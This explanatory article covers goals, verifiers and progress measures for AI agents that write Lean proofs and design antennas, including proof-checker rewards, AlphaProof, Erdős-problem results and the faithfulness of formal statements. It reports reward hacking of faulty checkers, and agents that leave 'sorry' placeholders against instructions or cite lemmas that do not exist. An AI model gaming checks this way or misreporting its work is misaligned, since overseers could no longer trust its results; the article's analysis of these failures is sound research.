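# Goals and progress measures for AI agents in science: formal proofs and physical designs

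## What an agent needs to be told: the goal, the test and the signs of progress

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to what they return. Most current agents consist of a large language model (a neural network trained on text and code) and a computer on which the model can write programs, run them and read the output. Researchers use such agents to write mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check, and to design physical things, such as antennas, using engineers' simulation software.

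An agent that works unattended for hours must be able to tell when it is done, and it helps a great deal if it can tell earlier whether it is making progress. This involves three things that people often confuse. The goal is what the scientist actually wants. The verifier is a procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a finished candidate. A progress measure estimates, before the work is finished, how close it is to success.

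A problem can have a verifier without a progress measure, or the reverse. Most of this distinction appears in Minsky's 1960 survey, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, which calls a problem well-defined if it comes with a systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable. In principle, a program can solve any such problem by trying every candidate until one passes. In practice that takes far too long (chess has some 10^120 lines of play), so something has to direct the search. Minsky also describes a comparator, a device that picks the better of any two attempts. If its choices are consistent, it defines progress but no goal, so the machine can only do its best in the time allowed.

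### One theorem

Suppose the goal is a correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The verifier can be Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people, and increasingly language models, write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Lean is the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). Its library, Mathlib, holds over two million lines of curated code and covers most of undergraduate mathematics. A small core program called the kernel checks proofs, and users can also export a proof and check it independently (de Moura, 2026, *The State of Lean*).

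Lean keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof. The statement is code that expresses a claim, true or false. The proof is further code, and the kernel accepts it only if it establishes exactly that claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, shows why this matters with the following attempt at Fermat's theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

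In words: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. Lean compiles this without complaint, and it is false. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it will ever compile, so an agent that received this line as its task could work forever. (Adding the condition that a, b and c are positive repairs it.)

*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) observes that once the statement is fixed, a user can essentially trust whatever proof an AI system supplies. But the kernel checks only the proof, and there is no comparable check on whether a formal definition captures the informal idea behind it. According to the Lean manual, the blue double check mark beside a proved theorem likewise certifies the proof only relative to the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports.

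The verdict on a complete proof gives an agent almost no sign of progress, because a proof with one missing step fails just as an empty file does. The agent can count the lemmas (intermediate results) it has proved, but even after it proves ten of eleven, the entire difficulty may lie in the last one.

### One device

In *From Prompt to Prototype* (Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues, 2026), an agent designed a satellite-navigation antenna, with its filter and amplifier, on a single circuit board. The agent, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, operated three professional design programs through scripts. The work took about two hours.

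The goal here is a board that receives satellite signals well once it is built. The verifier was a list of completion criteria at the end of the prompt: every specification met in simulation, automatic design-rule checks without violations, a visual inspection of the layout, and complete fabrication data. The agent could stop when it had met these criteria. Measuring progress took almost no extra work, because a simulation returns numbers for bad designs as well as good ones. On standard board material, the simulated antenna radiated only 28% of the power fed into it, too little for the required gain (signal strength in the wanted direction). On a low-loss laminate it radiated 78%, so the agent chose the laminate.

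An agent can still misread numbers like these. The specification capped the axial ratio, which measures how far a wave departs from circular polarization, at 3 decibels (dB), and the design seemed stuck at exactly 3. The agent tested the feed line, ruled it out as the cause, and found that the fault lay in its own search, which had been changing one dimension at a time and sampling frequencies too coarsely. Varying two dimensions together brought the ratio down to 2.46 dB. Minsky had warned of a similar problem, that a comparator alone does no better than blind search because the searcher also needs some idea of which untried candidates resemble the good ones.

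All of these figures come from simulation. The design had passed its verifier, but when Heinrichs and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet fabricated the board or measured whether it met the goal.

### Learning from a score, and searching with one

A verifier's output can change the agent itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times with some randomness, a score called the reward goes to each attempt, and a training procedure adjusts the model so that the behaviour in high-scoring attempts becomes likelier. Then the cycle repeats, over many tasks. One common version for language models, which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe in a survey of verifier errors, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, receives the weight

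$$w_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \varepsilon}$$

where m is the mean reward over all the attempts at that problem, s is the standard deviation of those rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Say the model makes eight attempts and one succeeds, for a reward of 1 against 0 for the rest. The mean is 1/8, so the successful attempt lies 7/8 above it and gets a strong push upwards, while each failure gets a weak push down. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. That is the trouble with a sparse reward, one that arrives only at the end of an attempt, and rarely. A reward is "verifiable" when a verifier computes it, with no human or model passing judgement.

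The same kind of score can steer a search that involves no training. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, used a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate designs and builds each new generation by altering and recombining the better ones. In one of their two versions, the population was 200 antennas, each written as a short program of commands for bending and joining wire. A run like this can produce a good design, but it doesn't make the algorithm better at designing antennas. The team can still reuse the set-up. The mission's requirements changed while the first antennas were in flight-qualification testing, and according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team changed little besides the scoring functions and had two new prototypes built and tested within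 a month. One of the new designs went into orbit in March 2006.

The agent that designed the navigation antenna belongs here too. The simulated figures steered its edits, and the model underneath stayed as it was.

### Four properties of a verifier

An ideal verifier would accept all correct work, reject all incorrect work, use little compute, and score partial success. No verifier in common use does all four well, and proof checkers and design simulators have nearly opposite weaknesses.

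Gupta and Joshi distinguish a verifier's false-positive rate, the probability that it accepts an incorrect response, from its false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a correct one. When simple programs compare mathematical answers with an answer key, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right. But on average they recognize only 86% to 93% of the right answers, partly because they fail to match equivalent forms such as "1/2" and "0.5". Software tests, by contrast, can accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed.

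Lean's kernel is about as good as verifiers get at accepting nothing wrong, a property logicians call soundness, but it can still have bugs. A release note from Lean (2026) describes one, fixed that July, that let malicious code make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem, including a false one. Developers can find and fix such a bug, after which the kernel is as strict as intended. A simulator's errors are harder to remove because they come from approximating the world. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) attributes the difference to subject matter: formal mathematics is a closed system in which a machine can verify each inference, whereas physics must also agree with experiment.

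Whether Lean accepts a correct proof depends on how it is written. Lean should accept a complete formal proof if the computer can handle its size. It will not accept a correct argument that has not been formalized, or one that skips an obvious step.

The computation needed to check a proof or evaluate a design varies widely. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and Buzzard reports on Xena that it exhausted the memory of his own machine. Compiling it took a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In the navigation-antenna project, a circuit simulation took two or three seconds and a detailed simulation of the electromagnetic field took three to five minutes, so at most about forty of the detailed simulations could run one after another in two hours. Cruder models allow far more runs. For a later NASA antenna, Globus, Linden and Lohn,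 in *Evolutionary Design of a Phased Array Antenna Element*, simplified the surface beneath the antenna to speed up evaluation. The limits they set on their three search stages add up to roughly 25 million evaluations.

Running so many evaluations is worthwhile only because each returns a graded score. The score for the Space Technology 5 antenna included a term that summed how far the simulated gain fell short of a target, over a grid of directions five degrees apart. A slightly better antenna therefore got a slightly better score, which the search could use to guide its next changes. A proof checker's verdicts give no such gradual signal. Minsky used the term "Mesa Phenomenon" for problems where a small change makes either no difference or a very large one, so a search that moves in small steps wanders without guidance.

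*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) formalizes both kinds of task. For a proof of theorem T, the agent must find a π for which Verifier(π, T) = 1. For a program or algorithm p with a numerical score V, it must find the p that maximizes V(p). Designs also fit the second form, but it doesn't specify when a candidate is good enough, so engineers add thresholds such as "at most 3 dB".

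### When the score and the goal come apart

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Simulated gain is a proxy for the gain of the built antenna, which is itself a proxy for a working radio link. Goodhart's law is usually paraphrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in the 1970s with monetary policy in mind.

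Part of the mechanism is statistical and operates even when nobody cheats. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error. Picking the highest of many scores favours high quality, but also errors that raise the score. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of the winner's lead over a typical candidate is error. A longer search finds a bigger lead on average, so the winning score also overstates the candidate's quality by more.

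Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Reinforcement learning readily produces it, because training strengthens whatever the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which Egashira and colleagues planted a fault in a checker for arithmetic problems, so that the word "python" could get a wrong answer accepted. The trained model answered 85.6% of problems correctly with a sound checker, but only 0.6% by the end of training with the faulty one. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this collapse, because using it earned too little reward for training to reinforce it.

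A high score can be worthless because somebody wrote the goal down wrongly or because they measured the right goal badly, and the two faults need different fixes. The faulty version of Fermat's theorem is a wrongly written goal, which the kernel checks accurately. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case from training. On a benchmark where models should infer a logical rule from examples, the checker looked only at the labels that the rule was supposed to predict, and one model simply listed labels on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker was right about every label, so the benchmark needs a different criterion, not a more accurate checker. More accuracy would fix the other kind of fault, as when a language model acting as a judge of correctness approves an answer consisting of a single colon.

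Lohn and colleagues had to deal with both simulation error and changing requirements when they designed one antenna. The mission required a gain of at least 0 dB over a range of angles, and they set the target in one of their scores at 0.5 to allow for simulation error. That margin didn't help when the mission's requirements changed, and they needed a new score. Even their physical test needed interpretation. They describe the antenna as fully compliant based on measurements in a test chamber, although the measured signal reflection was slightly above the permitted limit. They blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would comply once they corrected the mismatch.

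The navigation antenna's specification has a small gap. It required the amplifier to have a noise figure (the noise it adds to the signal) below 1 dB, and the simulated amplifier reached 0.77 dB. Midway through, the engineer asked for a filter in front of the amplifier to keep out phone and WiFi signals. With the filter, the noise figure of the whole chain is 1.69 dB, but the specification sets no limit for the whole chain. That may be acceptable for a navigation receiver, but somebody has to decide, because a better simulator would only make the figure more precise.

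## How a proof checker becomes a training reward

Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, and a training procedure can use that result directly as a reward. The model receives a formal statement without its proof and writes one, Lean compiles it, and the training procedure uses the resulting reward to update the model. Training is difficult on hard theorems because Lean rejects almost every attempt, so the reward rarely varies.

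### One pass through the loop

Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, show the loop on a problem from a 2002 American school competition: prove that the roots of (2x + 3)(x − 4) + (2x + 3)(x − 6) = 0 add up to 7/2. The model receives this as a Lean theorem about complex numbers and writes the whole proof in one go. Its plan is right, since the left side factors into (2x + 3)(2x − 10), which gives the roots −3/2 and 5. But to get from 2x + 3 = 0 to x = −3/2, it uses the tactic `linarith`. A tactic is a command that transforms what remains to be proved, and this one works only for numbers with an ordering. Lean has no such ordering for the complex numbers, so it returns an error and the proof scores 0. Another proof with the same plan scores 1 because it uses `linear_combination`, which needs only algebra, and Lean accepts it.

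The reward is 1 if Lean verifies the proof and 0 otherwise. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same rule, but gives a penalty instead of 0 for syntax errors, unfinished goals and proofs that run out of time. It ignores Lean's warnings about redundant steps, so these are allowed. The proof must still be complete, which requires a separate check because Lean has a placeholder called `sorry` that closes any goal without proving it, and a file containing `sorry` still compiles.

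A model gets no reward until it proves something, so both teams first trained theirs on existing proofs. Zhang and colleagues used Lean at this stage too, to filter candidate proofs written by existing provers. Their extra round of training on proofs raised one model's score on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, from 48.2% to about 55%. A problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts passes. Reinforcement learning then added less than two points. Xin and colleagues had also gained about two points from it, starting from the same model. In these experiments, most of the improvement came from imitating good proofs. It is hard to say how much of that is due to Lean's filtering, because Zhang and colleagues also trained on public collections of proofs and on corrections written by another language model.

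### What 32 attempts teach

Both teams weighted the attempts with the group-relative formula. When the model writes G proofs of the same theorem, the weight, or advantage, of the proof with reward rᵢ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Zhang and colleagues set G to 32. Suppose that one proof passes, for a reward of 1, and the other 31 get 0. The mean is 1/32, or about 0.031, and the standard deviation is about 0.174. The successful proof has an advantage of (1 − 0.031)/0.174, or about 5.57, and each failure has −0.031/0.174, or about −0.18. If 16 of the 32 pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. With k successes, each success gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k), so training pushes the model more strongly towards rarer successes.

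Zhang and colleagues penalize failures, but the penalty makes no difference here. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling of the two rewards, so a reward of −1 for failure gives the same advantages as a reward of 0.

A group in which all 32 proofs fail still teaches the model nothing, and neither does one in which all 32 succeed.

Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in a proof, according to that proof's advantage. Zhang and colleagues give an update no further credit for raising a token's probability above 1.2 times its old value or lowering it below 0.8 times. This keeps one lucky proof from changing the model too much at once. But because every token in a proof shares the same advantage, the correct factorization in the failed proof about the roots would get the same downward push as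 the bad tactic.

If a model proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance that 32 independent attempts all fail is 0.999³², or about 97%. Only about 3% of groups therefore contain a success, and the computation spent on the rest is wasted. The same calculation for other success rates gives the following:

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of 32 with both successes and failures |
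|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 20 | 81% |
| 1 in 2 | almost 100% |
| 99 in 100 | 28% |

Larger groups of attempts help only slowly. For the 1-in-1,000 theorem, it takes about 700 attempts to have a 50% chance of at least one success. Changing the problems usually takes less compute.

### Finding problems of the right difficulty

The simplest remedy is to train only on theorems that the model sometimes proves. Zhang and colleagues kept statements that their model had proved between 2 and 16 times in 32 attempts. Xin and colleagues kept about 4,500 statements on which their model had a moderate success rate, so that groups of attempts would contain both correct and incorrect proofs. As a model improves, some theorems become too easy and others come within reach, so a long training run has to repeat the selection, which makes it a curriculum. Zhang and colleagues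 got a smaller improvement from a stronger starting model, and they suspect that the mathematical areas and intrinsic difficulty of the statements matter as well as the success rate.

Selection requires many statements to choose from, but people have written relatively little formal mathematics. Most teams therefore use autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. Zhang and colleagues trained a translator on about 30,000 pairs of informal and formal statements, then used it and existing collections to assemble 1.52 million formal statements. They had verified proofs with detailed explanations for only 220,000 of these. The others can still serve as reinforcement learning tasks, because Lean can check a model's proof of a statement even when no proof is already known.

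About 78% of the translations compiled, and only 49% passed a test of whether they were faithful and complete. Mistranslations matter a great deal when somebody wants to know whether a particular conjecture is true. They matter less for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise claim and a proof of it can still be checked. False statements are a bigger waste, because every attempt to prove one fails however good the model becomes. An obvious fix is to let the model earn the reward by disproving the statement instead.

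A curriculum for one hard theorem can consist of easier variants, such as a special case or a version with an extra assumption. If a model proves the theorem once in a million attempts and some variants once in 20, nearly all its successful proofs will be of the variants. Training on the variants helps only if the skill carries over to the original theorem.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used disproofs and variants at a much larger scale. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the method in *Nature* in November 2025. The company had announced the system's results on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the oldest and most prestigious mathematics contest for school students, more than a year earlier.

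AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, a reinforcement learning algorithm that had learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position is what remains to be proved, a move is a tactic, and Lean computes the next position. AlphaProof searches a tree of positions by selecting a promising one, trying tactics there, and passing the results back up the tree to guide the next selection.

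*Alphaproof and the IMO*, a set of slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, shows a reward of −1 for each tactic in the proof environment, which differs slightly from the single bit described above. A proof of 10 tactics then totals −10 and a proof of 25 totals −25, so training favours short proofs. Predicting the total also amounts to predicting how many steps remain. AlphaProof doesn't use the group-relative formula, but it has the same basic problem, because a search that never finishes a proof provides no proof to learn from.

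Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that the training data started as about a million problems in ordinary language. A version of the company's Gemini model translated them into Lean. Boulay and colleagues report that this produced 80 million formal statements, or about 80 per problem, with variations in syntax and logic. Over several weeks AlphaProof proved or disproved millions of statements, and training on each verified proof made the language model better at handling harder ones.

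On the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the contest. It generated variants of each problem, up to millions according to Hubert and colleagues, and learned from the ones it could prove until it found a full solution to the original. This uses a lot of computation to adapt the model to a single problem.

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. One of these three was the hardest problem in the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof did not solve either combinatorics problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

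The systems had help and extra time. People translated the six problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems also had help finding the answers they had to prove. One problem was to find all pairs of numbers (a, b) with a certain property, and the formal theorem states that (1, 1) is the only such pair. Lean can check a proof of that statement, but the pair has to be found first. According to a passage of the *Nature* paper quoted by a reader in the online thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python programs, generated hundreds of candidate answers and found the correct one for every problem that needed it.

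General-purpose models soon did better without Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 of 42 at the 2025 olympiad, enough for gold. OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits.

### A general model with a compiler

Lean remained useful for problems nobody had solved. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, Google DeepMind, May 2026) reports the first large-scale test of formal proof search on open problems. The search mainly uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model. Lean's output goes back to the model as text, and nothing in the loop retrains the model.

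Their basic agent starts with a Lean file from the user, in which `sorry` stands in for the proof and markers surround the parts that the agent may change. The model edits the file, Lean compiles it after every edit, and any error message goes into the model's next turn. If a session ends without a proof, the model records its findings in a comment in the file, and the next session starts from there. Many copies run independently in parallel, and they all stop when one finds a proof. A separate program then checks that the agent hasn't altered the theorem or added an axiom.

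The most capable agent has two additional features. It can send gaps in a proof to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. Its copies also share a pool of unfinished proofs, called sketches, which evolve like the antennas in a genetic algorithm. Evolutionary search needs graded scores, but Lean doesn't provide them for unfinished proofs, so a cheaper model ranks up to seven sketches at a time for clarity, plausibility and novelty. The rankings are used to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. The search favours highly rated sketches, with a bonus for ones it has rarely tried.

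The study's worked example is problem 125 in an online catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and it had been open since 1996. It involves two sets: the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of one member from each set have positive lower density, meaning that their share of the numbers up to N stays above some fixed positive level as N grows. The file left the answer open, so the agent had to decide between true and false and prove its choice.

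The agent chose "false" as the answer and split the proof into four claims. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes. The fourth, that the density is zero, was more or less the original problem. The agent judged this claim too big and broke it into three steps: some powers of 3 lie very close to powers of 4, the sums leave gaps at those scales, and the density is therefore zero. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved every remaining step in under three minutes.

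A yes-or-no checker can even help design something. Tsoukalas and colleagues marked the parameter schedule of an optimization algorithm as editable, and the agent found a new schedule together with a proof that the algorithm converges faster than mathematicians had previously shown.

### Nine of 353

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the most capable agent on all 353 Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into Lean by early February 2026, out of more than 1,200 in the catalogue. It solved nine, about 2.5%, including two questions that had been open for 56 years. On conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), it proved 44 of 492, about 9%.

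We can infer little about the two collections from the difference between these rates, because the problems were selected differently. Nobody picked the Erdős problems for being easy to solve, although problems that are easy to state in Lean are probably over-represented. Gemini chose 500 of 2,649 OEIS conjectures, with instructions to avoid famous problems and prefer good candidates for automated proof. A Lean upgrade then ruled out eight. Gemini also translated the conjectures into Lean. To guard against translation errors, the agent had to prove that each formal definition produced the first few terms of the sequence, and people reviewed the successes.

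Another ratio people cite is 13 of 700, from a study in which an AI system screened Erdős problems in ordinary language. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 include problems whose solutions the system found in existing literature, so the ratio isn't a success rate for proofs.

Solving an Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computation, not counting the 344 problems the agent failed to solve. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that finding the tractable problems was itself a significant expense, but give no total. If each of the 353 problems had cost $300, the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. The true figure could well be higher, because the agent could run up to 3,000 sessions on a problem before giving up. A later test by the research group Epoch AI fixes the budget in advance. An agent gets one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures,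 with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and its score is the fraction it resolves.

To test whether the additions to the basic agent were worthwhile, Tsoukalas and colleagues returned to the nine solved problems with four versions of the agent. The basic version solved all nine. The table shows the two problems with the lowest success rates. Each percentage comes from ten runs, each with ten copies of the model working in parallel.

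| Agent | Can call AlphaProof | Shares rated sketches | Solved #125 | Solved #152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | no | no | 10% | 80% |
| Basic with AlphaProof | yes | no | 20% | 80% |
| Basic with evolution | no | yes | 0% | 30% |
| Most capable | yes | yes | 50% | 10% |

The most capable agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic one on problems 125 and 138, and roughly half as cost-efficient on the others. With only ten runs per entry, the exact percentages are imprecise, but it's hard to see a general advantage for the more elaborate design, even though the choice of problems favoured it. It had already solved all nine, so any that only the basic agent could have solved would be missing from the comparison.

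The choice of language model mattered more. With either of two smaller Gemini models, the basic agent solved none of the nine problems in 100 attempts each. AlphaProof on its own also solved none, but it ran in its lower-compute search mode, without the training on variants that it had used at the olympiad, so the experiment doesn't show how the full system would have done.

Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches for a sample of unsolved problems. Often the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that merely reworded the theorem, and had left that lemma as `sorry`, even when told not to. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the agent described as established results from the literature, but that did not exist. The rating model had ranked these sketches highest despite instructions to mark down any sketch that leaves out the key idea, but Lean did not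 accept any of them as finished proofs.

### Since May 2026

Agents have become much better at producing long formal proofs. In June, *LeanMarathon* (2026) described an agent system that formalized all seven target theorems from two recent papers on Erdős problems, with 302 lemmas and theorems and no `sorry`. This is easier than discovering proofs, because the papers already contained the arguments.

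In August, as Liu recounts, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a proof in Lean. In September, a large swarm of its agents produced a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines. OpenAI presented it as a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, but critics disputed whether the formal statement faithfully captures the informal one. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as a Lean formalization of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note.

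By these standards, the nine Erdős problems and AlphaProof's silver medal look modest. It's less clear how much of the progress is due to rewards from a proof checker. A Lean file shows that a theorem is proved, but not how the model that wrote it was trained. The basic agent of May 2026 had also already shown how far a strong general model can get with only a compiler's error messages.

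## What a passed proof check establishes

Lean checks a proof only against the theorem stated in the file, so a person must still check that this statement matches the intended conjecture. Researchers call this match faithfulness. It matters most when an agent's proof is supposed to settle an open problem, because the agent tries to prove the formal statement as written, even if it contains mistakes.

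### Statements that miss the theorem

Kevin Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem lets a, b and c be zero. An agent allowed to submit disproofs, as AlphaProof was, would refute it almost at once by setting a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. Lean would correctly accept this disproof, which has no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

People at least notice when a famous theorem comes out false. They can easily miss a translation that makes the theorem too easy. Suppose someone repairs Buzzard's example by requiring positive numbers, but types one of the signs the wrong way round:

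`∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c < 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

No natural number is below zero, so no numbers meet the conditions, and the statement is true for that reason alone. Lean accepts a one-line proof of it.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses Lean translations of a statement from analysis, that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the real line, a compact set is closed and bounded.) One version omits the condition that the set contains at least one point, which makes it false, since a function on the empty set has no maximum. Another requires only that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at y, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of a leading system's translations departed from the original in some way.

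The ordinary wording of that theorem doesn't mention the empty set either. Mathematicians assume it is excluded, so a good translation has to add a condition that isn't in the text. Some texts are also wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests translations of 227 statements from university textbooks and flags 18 that were false as written or had lost their context during extraction. It has no answer key, because one statement can have several faithful versions in Lean.

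Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means. If a translator writes 3/2 without saying what kind of numbers 3 and 2 are, Lean treats them as natural numbers and drops the remainder. Yanahama and Sannai (2026) point out in *Lean Atlas* that the equation 3/2 = 1 is then true and easy to prove.

A program can sometimes check whether two Lean statements are equivalent by trying to prove each from the other. The test must restrict the methods of proof, since any two proved theorems imply each other, and an unrestricted search could count Fermat's Last Theorem as equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. It also needs a trusted Lean version to compare with, but a new conjecture usually exists only in prose. *AIProver* (2026) notes that no algorithm can decide in general whether a formalization matches its prose source, so a person or an AI model has to judge.

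### Four questions about a Lean file

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models, many of them with Lean code. According to DeMillo and Lipton's *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a hostile response to the release, the papers offered full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. OpenAI said each result took three hours on average, according to *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a Proofs and Prompts blog post by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman.

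Buzzard's post on Xena sets out four questions to ask before concluding that such a paper is correct:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

When he wrote in November, many of the papers were ones for which nobody had answered all four questions. He had no reason to expect failures, but he thought people should run the tests before claiming that Lean had confirmed the results.

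By Buzzard's count, about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some formalizations were finished. One of the 38 papers has a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code would wrongly assume that Lean had checked the whole conjecture.

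OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A proof that depends on a wrong sign wouldn't normally compile in Lean.

Similar gaps can appear when other people complete the proofs. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that completed formal proofs for three of the release's problems in theoretical computer science. One problem is to find a fixed set of matrices that can detect every nonzero formula up to a given size. The original result concerns number systems of positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself often enough gives 0. The system formalized the corresponding theorem for characteristic zero, where this never happens, as with ordinary fractions. Chen and colleagues say so clearly, but the heading of their case study still reads "in Every Positive Characteristic".

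### When the statement takes thousands of lines

A Lean expert can read Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem and spot the mistake in seconds. Other theorems involve concepts that Mathlib doesn't yet contain, so somebody has to define them first. In November 2026, a contributor proposed a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures. Stating the conjecture required over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

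The same problem arises with the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system built by the company Axiom has formally proved. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetries. According to the theorem, each one belongs to a known infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

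Buzzard considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If someone had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false and have no valid proof. But this reasoning rules out only mistakes that make the theorem false. If a definition on the list were too broad, the theorem would be weaker than intended but still provable. An accidental mistake in the definition of one particular group seems more likely to leave out the real group than to let in extra ones, so Buzzard's inference is good, but reading the definitions would be better.

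People don't have to read a whole project to check what a theorem says. Yanahama and Sannai built a tool that finds the parts that can affect a chosen theorem's meaning. It starts from the statement and follows the definitions used there, then the definitions those use, until it reaches Mathlib, which it treats as trusted. It always includes axioms, but leaves out anything that appears only inside the proof of a theorem, because the kernel has already checked the proof and nothing in it can change what the theorem says.

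For one theorem about Brownian motion, this cut the number of items to review from 227 to 14. For Carleson's theorem, a deep result about Fourier series, it cut the number from 1,963 to 5. The reduction depends on how much of a project consists of proofs. It averaged 94% to 99% in three projects made up mostly of proofs, but was only 27% in a cryptography project made up mostly of definitions. Yanahama and Sannai counted items but didn't measure review time, and five difficult definitions could easily take longer to review than fifty simple ones.

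### How often AI translations are faithful

Chen and colleagues measured how often their system correctly translates research-level statements into Lean, using 143 theorem statements from recent papers in theoretical computer science. For each one, an agent searched Mathlib and a computer science library for suitable definitions, wrote any that were missing, and drafted a Lean statement. It then compiled the statement, compared its meaning with the original, and revised it if it found a problem. The agent made one final submission per theorem, which counted as a success if it compiled and a separate AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged it faithful to the original.

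| Model inside the agent | Compiled | Compiled and judged faithful | Judged faithful with Claude Code instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 97% | 57% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99% | 62% | 29% |

Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, was the strongest alternative tested with the same two models. With each model, over 50 of the 143 statements compiled but failed the final review. Most of these had presumably passed the agent's own review, so a model's approval of its own translation is weak evidence that the translation is correct.

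The 57% and 62% figures describe first submissions by two models on difficult material, before any person has looked at them, and they depend on the judgement of GPT-6.1 Sol. They are not the share of all Lean-checked theorems that mean what people think they mean. The benchmark originally used an automatic test of logical equivalence, but Chen and colleagues replaced it because, on theorems this hard, the test can run out of time even when the translation is correct.

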